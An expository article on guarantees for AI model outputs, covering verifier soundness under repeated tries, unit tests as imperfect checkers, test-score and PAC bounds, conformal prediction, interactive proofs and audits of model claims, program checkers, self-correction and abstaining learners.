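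When the total risk is small, it is close to k × s. Bob can therefore keep it below a chosen limit by dividing that limit by the number of tries he is willing to make and using a verifier with that soundness error. For a million tries and a total risk of one in a million, he needs s = 10^−12. It is enough to run the original verifier six times for each try and accept only if all six runs accept.

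A model that is sometimes right about a question may produce a right answer before the verifier accepts a wrong one. Iyengar gives an exact formula for repeated independent tries on one question. The chance of ending with a right answer is the chance that the verifier accepts any answer, multiplied by the share of acceptances that are right. More tries make it more likely that Bob gets an accepted answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right.

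Across a mix of questions that the model gets right and wrong, however, accepted answers become less reliable with more tries. Imagine 900 questions that the model always answers and proves correctly, and 100 that it always gets wrong. With s = 0.01 and one try each, the verifier accepts the 900 right answers and about one wrong one. With up to 100 tries each, it still accepts 900 right answers but about 63 wrong ones, because the extra tries all go to questions the model gets wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.1% to nearly 7%.

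A checker with a higher error rate reaches this point sooner. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, there is a 56% chance that it will accept at least one in 16 tries on a question the model cannot solve. In Bae's simulation, where mathematics and programming problems shared a pool of attempts, a checker with that error rate accepted wrong answers to most of the unsolvable problems.

The same arithmetic applies when many people ask one question each. If a million people use a verifier with s = 0.01 and the model is wrong for 10% of them, the verifier will accept at most 1,000 wrong answers on average. With s = 2^−23, it would accept at most about 119 of a billion wrong answers on average. Each person's risk is still at most s, but a company that serves all of them should expect some false acceptances and choose s accordingly.

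A user who sees only the successful attempt can't tell how many failures came before it. A company might run its model 10,000 times and publish the one output that passed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about this in software testing, where some checks pass or fail at random. If engineers rerun such a check until it passes, they select for programs that passed by luck, so the book recommends recording every attempt.

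A sceptical reader can also rerun the verifier with new random choices, if the prover is still available to answer. Because the output is now fixed, a wrong output passes this run with probability at most s, no matter how many attempts the company made. When s = 0, the number of attempts doesn't matter and no rerun is needed, because the verifier never accepts a wrong output. For example, the two factors Cole presented in 1903 multiply to 2^67 − 1, however many wrong ones he may have tried first.

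### Experiments with imperfect checkers

Programmers often check AI-written code with unit tests, which run a program on a fixed set of inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a wrong program handles those inputs correctly, it passes every time, so the tests have a soundness error of 1 as a verifier for "this program is correct on all inputs", even if they catch most wrong programs in practice.

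In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured what happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes tests like these. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ approximated the ground truth. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

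Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. This share limits what retrying can achieve, so some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of tries. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Its values for Llama 3.1 8B come from their measurements on HumanEval+. In this model, about 58% of the tasks are easy, and Llama writes a correct program for them 87% of the time. On the other 42%, it succeeds 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

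With these values, 16% of the programs that pass on the first try are wrong. If the first program fails, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. Of the programs that pass on the second try, 42% are wrong, and on the third try, 58% are. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third try does more harm than good on average, even if it costs nothing to run.

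The experiments showed the same pattern. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. When it was low, the best limit varied a lot between models. They could not explain why the share of wrong programs rose much faster for some models than for others.

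Iyengar later used HumanEval data from 17 models to look at the other conditional probability, that a wrong program passes the tests, and the ranking was reversed. Wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests 1.5% of the time, while those by GPT-4o passed 31% of the time. The two findings can both be true because GPT-4o makes so few mistakes that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct than a weaker model's, even though its mistakes are harder to catch.

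An error rate measured with one model may not hold for the next. A test set that looked reliable may let through many more wrong programs after an upgrade, so Iyengar recommends measuring again whenever the model changes. A proven soundness error needs no new measurement because it applies to every prover. For this reason, Stroebl and colleagues treat programs that check formal proofs as an exception to their results. Such a checker accepts no wrong proofs, so a model can make as many attempts as the budget allows.

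### What a rejection means

A rejected answer may be wrong, or it may be right with a proof that failed. A user can't tell which from soundness. In the first example, the verifier rejects about 495 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so about 91% of rejected answers are wrong. But if a model is right 90% of the time and can prove only a tenth of its right answers, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier rejects 810 right ones and about 99 wrong ones, so about 89% of rejected answers are right.

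A right answer may also fail because the model runs out of time. In the benchmark by Shu and colleagues, a session that runs past ten minutes counts as a failure, even if the model was about to send a valid proof.

An informal checker may also be at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of the checking programs for a set of software tasks. The audit found 28 defects, of which 24 caused the programs to reject valid work and only 2 let invalid work through.

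A strict checker makes acceptance more informative and rejection less so. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares two ways of checking whether an AI agent has completed a task on a website. Programs written by a model to check outcomes accepted 3.5% of failed outcomes and 77.8% of successful ones. A model that judged each outcome directly accepted 31.7% and 98.6%, respectively. Acceptance by the programs multiplies the odds of success by about 22, compared with about 3 for the direct judgments. Rejection by the programs multiplies the odds of failure by about 4, compared with about 49 for the direct judgments.

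After a rejection, Bob can ask the same model for a new answer, or for a new proof of the old one if he suspects that only the proof was flawed. Both count as tries when he adds up the risk. For a yes-or-no question, he can also ask for a proof of the opposite answer, since rejecting a "yes" doesn't prove "no".

When many questions share a limited number of tries, it helps to know which ones are worth another attempt. Bae tested this with a perfect checker and a very weak model, giving tries first to the mathematics problems that a related model had solved most often in the past. With an average of 16 tries per problem, this raised the share of solved problems from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no method did noticeably better than taking the unsolved problems in turn.

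Bob can also switch to a better model, as Amit and colleagues suggest, and keep the same verifier. But different models often fail on the same questions. When Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on 128 mathematics problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time on 38 of the problems.

Bob can also stop and treat the question as unanswered. This avoids any further risk of a false acceptance, but it may discard a right answer. Iyengar measured this loss for an AI agent that repairs software. With one attempt at each, the agent fixed 32.5% of problems. When a learned checker had to approve each repair first, the agent fixed 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

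## How does it compare with guarantees about averages?

Most people who use a model have no verifier, only a score such as Bob's 90%. Statisticians can also give a guarantee for such a score, by proving how far it is likely to be from the model's true accuracy.

### What a test score proves

Suppose a tester draws m inputs independently from the input distribution, and the model answers a fraction p̂ of them correctly. If the true accuracy is p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score is off by more than a margin t:

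Pr[|p̂ − p| > t] ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, t is 0.01 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for m gives ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 test inputs. This number is the same for any model and any task, however many possible inputs there are. Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs. A benchmark of 1,000 questions gives a margin of about 4.3 points, so Bob's 90% would mean an accuracy between 85.7% and 94.3%.

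Showing that errors are very rare takes far more tests. If a model's error rate is at least one in a million, the probability that it passes all m random tests is at most (1 − 10^−6)^m, which falls to 5% at about three million tests. A tester who sees no failures in three million tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total to say the same. Each test also needs a known correct answer. The even smaller soundness error in the benchmark by Shu and colleagues follows from a mathematical proof, without any tests.

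These calculations assume that the model was fixed before the tester drew the inputs. If the developers trained it on the test questions, the score could be far too high. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) therefore assumes that testers collect their data after training and that nobody changes the model afterwards.

Using one test for many models also takes more inputs. If developers choose 100 models before seeing any scores, about 41,500 inputs are enough to put all 100 scores within one percentage point of the models' true accuracies. For models chosen in advance, the number of inputs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models. But developers often adjust each new model after seeing how the last one scored. Ngo and Kim (2026) explain in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* that when each question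 depends on earlier answers in this way, the data needed for k questions grows roughly with the square root of k, which is much faster.

### Probably approximately correct learning

A test evaluates a finished model, while Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning gives a guarantee for the learning algorithm that produces the model.

Suppose a school wants to predict from hours of study who will pass an exam, using a rule of the form "students who study at least t hours pass". The learning algorithm sees the hours and results of some past students and chooses t. Let H be the class of all such rules, L(h) the error rate of a rule h on new students, and L(H) the lowest error rate that any rule in the class can reach. The algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every distribution of students and all positive ε and δ, enough examples let it output a rule h with

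Pr[L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

"Probably" refers to δ, the chance that the past students were an unrepresentative sample. "Approximately" refers to ε, the extra errors the definition allows. If even the best threshold is wrong about 15% of students, the algorithm may be wrong about 15% plus ε.

The number of examples needed is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For the exam rules, d is 1. A threshold can label one student either way, but if one student studied for three hours and another for five, no threshold passes the first and fails the second. A class with a larger d needs more examples, because more of its rules could fit the past students by luck. Testing one finished rule avoids this problem, so the calculation for it doesn't include d.

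The definition covers every distribution, so nobody has to know what the students are like. But the new students must come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the error rate is an average over the new students.

### What an average leaves open

There are about 100 million pairs of positive whole numbers below 10,000. If a model computes their greatest common divisors with an error rate of one in a million, it gets about 100 pairs wrong, and you can't tell which ones from the error rate.

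An adversary can search for the model's errors by comparing its answers on random pairs with those of an ordinary program for greatest common divisors, and would find a mistake after about a million pairs on average. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the adversary can then use that pair as often as they like. The search would be useless against Veronica's check, because a wrong divisor has no valid certificate.

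The errors may also fall mostly on one group of inputs, such as Bob's type of algebra question. To measure accuracy to one percentage point within a group that makes up 1% of the distribution, a tester needs about 18,400 of its members, and finding that many takes about 1.8 million random inputs. Couteau and colleagues point out that a tester can avoid drawing so many inputs by sampling from the group directly, but the tester must then know in advance which group to look at.

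A change in the distribution can make the score outdated. The usual measure of such a change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one set of inputs. If the distance is 1%, accuracy changes by at most one percentage point. The limit is much weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up 5% of the tested distribution, the bound that Couteau and colleagues derive allows accuracy to change by up to 50 points. They add that estimating the distance between two distributions is a separate statistical problem, which may need a lot of data.

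### Confidence scores and prediction sets

Some average guarantees are easy to mistake for statements about one answer. For example, Bob's model might give its answer of 42 a confidence of 90%. Such scores are calibrated if 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right, and likewise for every other confidence level. A model with 90% accuracy could be calibrated by giving every answer 90% confidence, but Bob would then learn nothing new about his question from the score.

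Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, gives each input its own set of possible answers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a drug should lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg.

In the simplest version of the method, the doctor has a prediction model and the records of, say, 99 earlier patients whose data was not used to train it. The doctor calculates the gap between the predicted and actual change for each patient, sorts the gaps, and takes the 95th smallest, which might be 2.5 mmHg. If the model predicts a fall of 12.5 mmHg for the new patient, the range is 10 to 15 mmHg.

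This works because the new patient's gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 gaps. So it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%, and in that case the range contains the true value. The model doesn't have to be accurate, although a poor model leads to wide ranges. The only assumption is that the patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely.

If X is the new patient's data, Y the outcome and C(X) the range, the guarantee is

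Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − ε,

with ε = 0.05 in the example. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. The probability covers the random choice of the new patient as well as the earlier ones, so it is an average over everyone who might walk into the clinic. As Barber and colleagues note, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25. If these patients make up 4% of the total and the ranges are right for 99% of the others, the overall figure is still 95%.

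The patient presumably wants conditional coverage, which requires

Pr[Y ∈ C(X) | X = x] ≥ 1 − ε

for every possible x (strictly, for all but a set of inputs with probability zero). This is much closer to a per-input guarantee.

### Why coverage for each input is impossible without assumptions

Marginal coverage is distribution-free, meaning it holds whatever the relation between inputs and outcomes. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can offer distribution-free conditional coverage.

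This is because a patient's data can be so detailed that no earlier patient matches them exactly. Patients with exactly these data could always have a particular outcome, such as a rise of 80 mmHg, while everything else stays the same. The earlier records would then look no different, so the method would produce the same range for this patient. Since the guarantee has to hold in that case too, the range must include a rise of 80 mmHg with probability at least 95%. The same is true of every other outcome, so the range has to include almost everything.

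The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version of the theorem in which the average length of the range is infinite if the outcome can be any number. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive a similar result for tasks with finitely many answers. With ten possible answers and 95% coverage, the set must contain at least 9.5 of them on average. One could do equally well by ignoring the question and listing all ten answers 95% of the time and none otherwise.

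The theorem applies to inputs that have probability zero of appearing in the earlier data. A question to a language model is a finite string, so it could appear there, but this barely weakens the result. If an input has probability p and the method has seen n examples, the argument by Tibshirani and colleagues still works with 95% reduced by at most n × p. For example, if a method learns greatest common divisors from 100,000 random pairs of numbers below 10,000, n × p is about 0.001, so for any given pair the set must still contain at least 94.9% of all possible answers on average.

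This result doesn't apply to Veronica's check because the check isn't distribution-free. The method in the proof has only examples of the ground truth, so it can't rule out an exception at an input it hasn't seen. Whoever designed Veronica's check knew the definition of a greatest common divisor, which allows no exceptions.

Assumptions about the data can also make individual coverage possible. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if outcomes follow a straight-line relation with normally distributed noise, the standard interval has exactly 95% coverage at every input. This guarantee does not hold if the assumption is false.

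### Coverage for groups

A guarantee for groups falls between one for the average over all patients and one for each patient. Barber and colleagues first asked for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, including groups nobody thought of in advance. An easy way to get this is to use ranges with 99.5% marginal coverage. Only 0.5% of all patients then get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to one group of 10%, the error rate in that group is 5%. But the ranges may be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that distribution-free methods can do essentially no better.

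A guarantee for each group is easier to give if someone lists the groups first. A clinic could sort its patients by age and sex and apply the method to each group separately. Barber and colleagues also consider groups of similar patients, which may overlap. They show that if the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small compared with the number of earlier patients, the ranges can be nearly as narrow as those built by someone who knew the true distribution and used the same kind of range around the same model. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of earlier patients, no method does better than the easy way.

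*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) forms the groups with a second model, which estimates how reliable the first model is on each input. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on that estimate give six overlapping groups, one below and one above each threshold. With these groups, the method can't make up for poor coverage of doubtful inputs with very good coverage of easy ones. The guarantee for a single doubtful input is still only an average over each of its groups.

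Other researchers have dealt with shifts in the distribution where the mix of patients changes but the relation between their data and their outcomes doesn't. Their methods give more weight to earlier patients of the kinds that have become more common. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that this restores marginal coverage exactly if the correct weights are known. In practice the weights are usually estimates, so the coverage depends on how accurate they are.

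### Proofs that a model is good on average

Interactive proofs can also support claims about averages. Suppose a client pays a company to train a model. The company could give a cryptographic proof that it ran the training program as promised, but the model might still be bad because the training data may have been poor. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification, in which the company proves that the model itself meets the PAC standard. Goldwasser and Rothblum later worked on self-proving models.

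A client can measure the model's error rate by testing it on a random sample. It is harder to find out whether an error rate of 15% is close to the best that the class of rules allows, and a prover can help with this. In the exam example, suppose 15% of all students studied for less than three hours and passed, and another 15% studied for more than five hours and failed. A threshold below three hours is wrong about the whole second group, and a threshold of three hours or more is wrong about the whole first group, so no threshold can have an error rate below 15%. The prover only has to name the two groups, and the client can check their sizes with a small random sample.

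Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to rules made up of d separate thresholds. The number of examples needed to learn such a rule grows in proportion to d, while the number needed to verify one grows roughly with the square root of d, if the verifier accepts an error rate of up to about twice the best possible. They also constructed a class of rules for which verification needs about as many examples as learning.

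In another of their protocols, the prover can get the correct output for any input it chooses, while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier asks the prover for the outputs it needs and mixes in some questions whose answers it already knows. It will probably catch a prover that lies too often on one of those questions.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a learner who has to choose the better of two models with the help of two competing provers, at least one of them honest. The motivating example is a researcher comparing two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking a single prediction may require an expensive laboratory experiment. In the simplest protocol, the learner sends random inputs to both provers, and each reports the correct answers and the outputs of both models. If the reports differ, the learner checks one value on which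 they disagree and uses the report of the prover who was right about it, so it needs at most one experiment, however many inputs there are.

When both models are very accurate, random inputs rarely show which is better. Canetti and colleagues therefore developed a protocol in which the provers help the learner sample from the inputs on which the models disagree. For uniformly distributed inputs, the learner obtains, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, and still checks only one correct answer. With a single prover, the learner would have to check almost every possible input. However, an honest prover may need exponential computation.

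Ngo and Kim designed certificates that a company can publish once, with its model, for anyone to check later. They treat training as a series of k questions about the data, such as which change to the parameters would most reduce the average error. The certificate lists the answers. A user checks all of them against a sample of their own data and reruns the algorithm with the listed answers to confirm that it produces the published model. Because the user sees all the questions at once, the user's sample only has to grow with the logarithm of k, whereas the company's has to grow with about the square root of k. Rerunning the algorithm takes about as long as the original run, so the user saves little computation.

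These certificates partly solve the problem of changed distributions. If the check succeeds, with high probability the model is valid for the user's population, even if the company trained it on a different one. If the populations differ in a way that matters to the training algorithm, the check will probably fail.

Couteau and colleagues consider an auditor checking a company's claim about a finished model, such as its accuracy or how often it produces harmful outputs. In their simplest protocol, the auditor draws a random sample of inputs, the company reports the result on each, and the auditor rechecks a random subset. If false reports shift the sample's score by one percentage point, at least 1% of the reports must be false. The chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore evaluates a few hundred outputs instead of the thousands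 a full test would take.

The auditor still has to collect the full sample of inputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the company can avoid this for data from a real population, unless the rate in question is close to 0 or 1. Computer-generated inputs take less work to check, but the result then applies only to the generator's distribution. The company also needs a new certificate whenever it changes the model.

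In all these systems, a dishonest prover has little chance of getting a false claim accepted, though refereed learning also requires an honest prover. These claims are about a model's average performance, which Amit and colleagues contrast with their own proofs for individual inputs. If the company proved that Bob's model has an accuracy of 90%, he could believe the figure without trusting the company, but he still wouldn't know whether the answer 42 was right.

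### When an average is enough

Guarantees about averages cover many tasks for which nobody can write a verifier. Testing requires correct answers only for the sampled inputs, which can come from people, experiments or later outcomes, while a verifier needs a formal ground truth that determines which answers are correct for every input. For example, nobody can prove in advance that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg, but a clinic can count how often such forecasts come true.

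The judges of the sample don't have to agree completely. In one protocol by Couteau and colleagues, the company and the auditor use different judges, for instance to decide which outputs are harmful. The protocol works if the gap between the errors it must tolerate and the errors it must catch is more than twice the judges' average disagreement. If the judges disagree on 2% of outputs and the auditor must accept claims that are off by up to one percentage point, the protocol can reliably reject only claims that are off by more than five points.

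A guarantee about averages works well when a small number of decisions can't matter much. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls such situations low-stakes in his essay *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). In them, people care only about average behaviour over a period that is long compared with the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. For example, if viewers' tastes change, film recommendations get worse until the developers retrain the model, but a few bad evenings do little harm, so even a change in the distribution is tolerable.

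In a high-stakes situation, one decision can do damage that retraining won't undo. If a wrong answer costs $1, an error rate of 10% costs 10 cents per answer on average. If a wrong answer costs $10 million, even an error rate of one in a million costs $10 per answer. Establishing that rate would take three million tests without a failure, and those tests wouldn't show how often the model fails when an attacker looks for its failures. In such situations, a worst-case guarantee is worth the work of writing a verifier.

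Users of self-proving models also need to know an average, verifiability, which is how often they will get an accepted answer. A tester can estimate it to within one percentage point from the same number of random inputs, about 18,400.

The table compares the guarantees. In the row on proofs about evaluations, g is the gap between the errors the auditor must tolerate and those the auditor must catch.

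| Guarantee | What it promises | For which inputs | Main assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Accuracy within one point, with 95% confidence | Average over the tested distribution | Independent random inputs; model fixed beforehand | About 18,400 inputs with known answers |
| PAC learning | A rule nearly as good as the best in its class, with probability 1 − δ | Average over the training distribution | New inputs come from the same distribution | Examples in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
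| Conformal prediction | The set contains the correct answer with probability at least 95% | Average over all inputs | Old and new examples are exchangeable | Extra examples with known answers; wide sets if the model is poor |
| Conformal prediction by group | The same, within each group | Average over each listed group | As above, with groups listed in advance | More examples or wider sets |
| PAC verification | The model is nearly as good as the best in its class | Average over the verifier's distribution | The verifier can draw random examples | Fewer examples than learning for some classes, about as many for others |
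| Refereed learning | The chosen model is nearly as good as the better of two | Average over a chosen distribution | At least one of two provers is honest | One check of the ground truth; possibly exponential work for the provers |
| Public certificate | The model is valid for the user's own population | Average over the user's distribution | Training consists of statistical questions about the data | A small sample and a rerun of the algorithm for each user |
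| Proof about an evaluation | The claimed rate is roughly right | Average over the audited distribution | Fixed model; agreed rules for judging outputs | About 1/g² evaluations for the company and 1/g for the auditor, up to constant factors |
| Soundness of a verifier | A wrong output passes with probability at most s | Every input | A formal ground truth and a verifier proved sound for it | Designing the verifier; a proof with every answer |

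## Can single answers be guaranteed without a proof from the model?

Bob's algebra model may never have learned to write proofs. If so, a verifier that requires them will reject nearly everything the model sends. Some older methods guarantee single answers from programs that give answers without proofs. They either check the program's answers to several related questions against each other or let a learner abstain when its examples leave any doubt about the answer. All of these methods require some prior knowledge of the ground truth.

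### Program checkers

A program checker tests a program's output on one input by running the same program on related inputs. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced the idea for ordinary software. One could also compare the output with a second program's, but *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) points out that both programs may contain the same mistake.

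Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, quote Blum's original definition. It covers every program P that always finishes, every input x, and every positive whole number k, which the user chooses:

- If P is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.
- If P's output on x is wrong, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

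The two parts resemble completeness and soundness, but they don't cover the case where P is right on x and wrong on some other input. The checker may then output either verdict, so BUGGY is evidence that P has a bug somewhere, but the answer to x may still be right.

Kompella and Adleman add that a useful checker must run much faster than any program for the task, not counting the time P takes to answer.

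### A checker for graph isomorphism

Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the labels on their vertices. Suppose P is a program that is meant to decide this, and it answers "yes" for G and H. The checker then uses P to work out which vertices correspond:

1. It marks one vertex of G and one vertex of H in the same way, for instance by attaching the same distinctive pattern of extra vertices to each.
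2. It asks P whether the marked graphs are isomorphic. If P answers "no", the checker moves the mark in H to another vertex and asks again. If P answers "yes", it keeps the pair.
3. It does the same for each remaining vertex of G, with a new mark each time.
4. Once every vertex has a partner, it compares the edges. Two vertices of G must be joined exactly when their partners in H are.

For example, let G have the edges 1–2 and 2–3, and let H have the edges a–b and a–c. The checker first marks 1 and a. A correct program returns "no", because 1 is at the end of its path and a is in the middle. The checker next tries 1 and b, gets a "yes", and then pairs 2 with a and 3 with c. This pairing turns the edges 1–2 and 2–3 into b–a and a–c, which are the edges of H.

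If G and H are not isomorphic, no pairing can pass the last step. Either P rejects every partner for some vertex, which contradicts its first answer, or the checker ends up with a pairing whose edges don't match. The checker outputs BUGGY in both cases, so it never accepts a wrong "yes".

If P answers "no", the checker uses the shuffling test from the benchmark by Shu and colleagues, running P each time to test whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. A correct program always passes, and a wrong "no" passes all k rounds with probability 2^−k.

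### How a checker differs from a proof

A checker uses only the program's answers to instances of its own task, whereas the prover in a proof system can send anything that helps, such as Bézout coefficients or a colouring. For example, the isomorphism program outputs only "yes" or "no", so the checker has to build its evidence from those answers. The model doesn't have to be trained to write proofs, and the same checker works for every program that attempts the task.

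This restriction also makes some tasks harder to check. A task has a checker if both its "yes" and its "no" answers have interactive proofs in which the honest prover only needs to solve more instances of the same task. Some interactive proofs require the honest prover to do more. For example, the standard proof that no set of values meets a list of logical conditions requires the prover to count solutions, but a program for the task only decides whether one exists.

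Early designers built each checker for a single function, using that function's special algebraic or combinatorial properties. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2008) presents the first checkers for a wide class of functions defined only by how hard they are to compute. The class includes deciding whether a graph is connected. These checkers need less circuit depth than the best possible program for the function.

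The definition also assumes that P is a fixed program whose answers don't depend on earlier questions. A language model that can see earlier questions in a conversation doesn't meet this condition, so a checker would have to start a new conversation for each question. The isomorphism checker is safe even without this assumption, because it compares the edges itself and the shuffling test works against any prover.

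A bigger problem for learned models is that the first part of the definition protects a program from rejection only if it is correct on all inputs. For two graphs with ten vertices, the checker may ask the model up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 questions to find the pairing. The model could get any of them wrong, as in a long exchange with a verifier, so the checker could reject many correct answers from a model with 99% accuracy.

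### Self-correction

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to get right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. Their method, which Warmbrand's guide explains, is simplest for a linear function, one where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Suppose the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 100, arithmetic wraps around at 101, and f(x) = 5x. A program P computes f correctly on every input except 20, where it outputs 7 instead of 100. P is about 99% accurate, but anyone who uses it to compute f(20) gets the wrong answer every time.

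A self-corrector picks a random number r and computes P(20 + r) − P(r). Because f is linear, this equals f(20) whenever both of P's answers are right. If r is 37, for example, P(57) is 83 and P(37) is 84, so the difference is −1, which wraps around to 100. The result can be wrong only if r is 0 or 20, because the calculation then uses P(20). The chance of that is 2/101, or about 2%.

The same reasoning works for any input x. Since r is equally likely to be any number, so is x + r. If P errs on 1% of inputs, each of its two answers is wrong with probability 1%, and the difference is wrong with probability at most 2%. The corrector repeats this five times with new values of r and takes the majority result. The majority can be wrong only if at least three of the five results are wrong, which has probability at most 10 × 0.02³ = 0.00008, or less than 1 in 10,000.

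P's error rate of 1% is an average over inputs. The corrector turns it into a guarantee for each input, in which the only randomness is the corrector's choice of r. An adversary who knows that P fails on 20 therefore can't make a wrong answer more likely by asking for f(20).

However, the corrector needs a fixed program with a low error rate, so unlike soundness, the promise doesn't cover every prover. A cheating prover that saw 57 and 37 together could choose two answers that differ by any amount it liked.

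### Testing the program without knowing the answers

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore paired the corrector with a self-tester, which estimates the error rate without a list of correct answers. For a linear function, the tester picks random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). A program that outputs 0 on every input would pass this check, because 0 + 0 = 0, so the tester also checks that P's output rises by the right amount (5 in the example above) when the input rises by 1.

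Warmbrand gives the numbers of repetitions for testing multiplication modulo R, which is the remainder when the product of two numbers is divided by R. The tester calls the program about 21,000 times. It then has at least a 99% chance of failing any program that errs on at least 1/16 of inputs, and at least a 99% chance of passing any that errs on at most 1/864. It may pass or fail a program with an error rate between those two.

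The corrector for this task randomly splits each factor in two, which turns one product into four products of random numbers. If the program errs on at most 1/16 of inputs, it gets all four right with probability at least 3/4. After 56 rounds, or 224 calls to the program, the most common result is correct with probability at least 99%.

Kompella and Adleman built a checker on the same principle, for computing the remainder of a^b after division by m. RSA encryption relies on this calculation. Their checker picks a random exponent f and tests whether P's answers satisfy a^b × a^f = a^(b+f). If P gives 4 for the remainder of 3^5 after division by 7, and f is 2, the checker multiplies 4 by the remainder of 3^2, which is 2, and gets 8, or 1 after division by 7. The remainder of 3^7 is 3, so P has a bug. (The right answer was 5, and 5 × 2 = 10 does leave 3.)

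This test can miss a wrong answer if P is also wrong about the random exponents. The checker therefore first establishes that P is right on most exponents. It starts with very short exponents and repeatedly doubles their length, using P's answers on the shorter ones to test the longer ones. The number of multiplications the checker needs grows with log log b, while the number needed by the fastest method they knew for computing the answer grows with log b. For an exponent with 2,048 binary digits, log b is about 2,048 and log log b is about 11, though the actual numbers of multiplications also depend on constant factors.

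### Which functions have this structure?

Self-correction requires the function f to be random self-reducible, which means f(x) can be computed easily from the values of f at a few other inputs, each of which is random when taken alone. Warmbrand's examples include integer multiplication, modular exponentiation, and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields.

The equation doesn't have to be linear. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of products of its entries, like the determinant but with only plus signs. To find the permanent of A, a corrector picks a random matrix R and runs the program on A + R, A + 2R, ..., A + (n + 1)R. In a large enough finite field, each of these is a uniformly random matrix. The correct answers all lie on the graph of one polynomial of degree at most n, so n + 1 of them determine it, and its value at 0 is the permanent of A. If the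 program is wrong on at most 1/(3n) of matrices, all the answers are right with probability roughly 2/3, and repeating the process can increase this probability.

Most tasks that people train models for have no known equation of this kind. Nobody has a formula that gives a photo's correct label from the correct labels of random images, and knowing the answers to a few random algebra questions wouldn't give Bob the answer to his own. The random questions also have to come from a distribution on which the model is accurate. Adding random numbers to all the pixels of a photo produces something that looks like static, and a model's score on ordinary photos doesn't show how well it handles static.

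### Learners that abstain

Another approach changes the learning algorithm. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) consider programs that can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". An algorithm whose program always answers "I don't know" would be reliable, so they also require the algorithm to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs. In PAC learning, ε instead limits the share of extra errors.

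The exam example shows how this is possible. Suppose students pass exactly when they study for at least t hours, but nobody knows t. Past students who studied for 2, 4 and 5 hours failed, and those who studied for 7 and 9 hours passed, so t must be more than 5 and at most 7. For any t in that range, a student who studies for 4 hours fails and one who studies for 8 hours passes, so the learner can be certain about both without knowing t. A student who studies for 6 hours passes if t is 5.5 but fails if t is 6.5, so the learner abstains.

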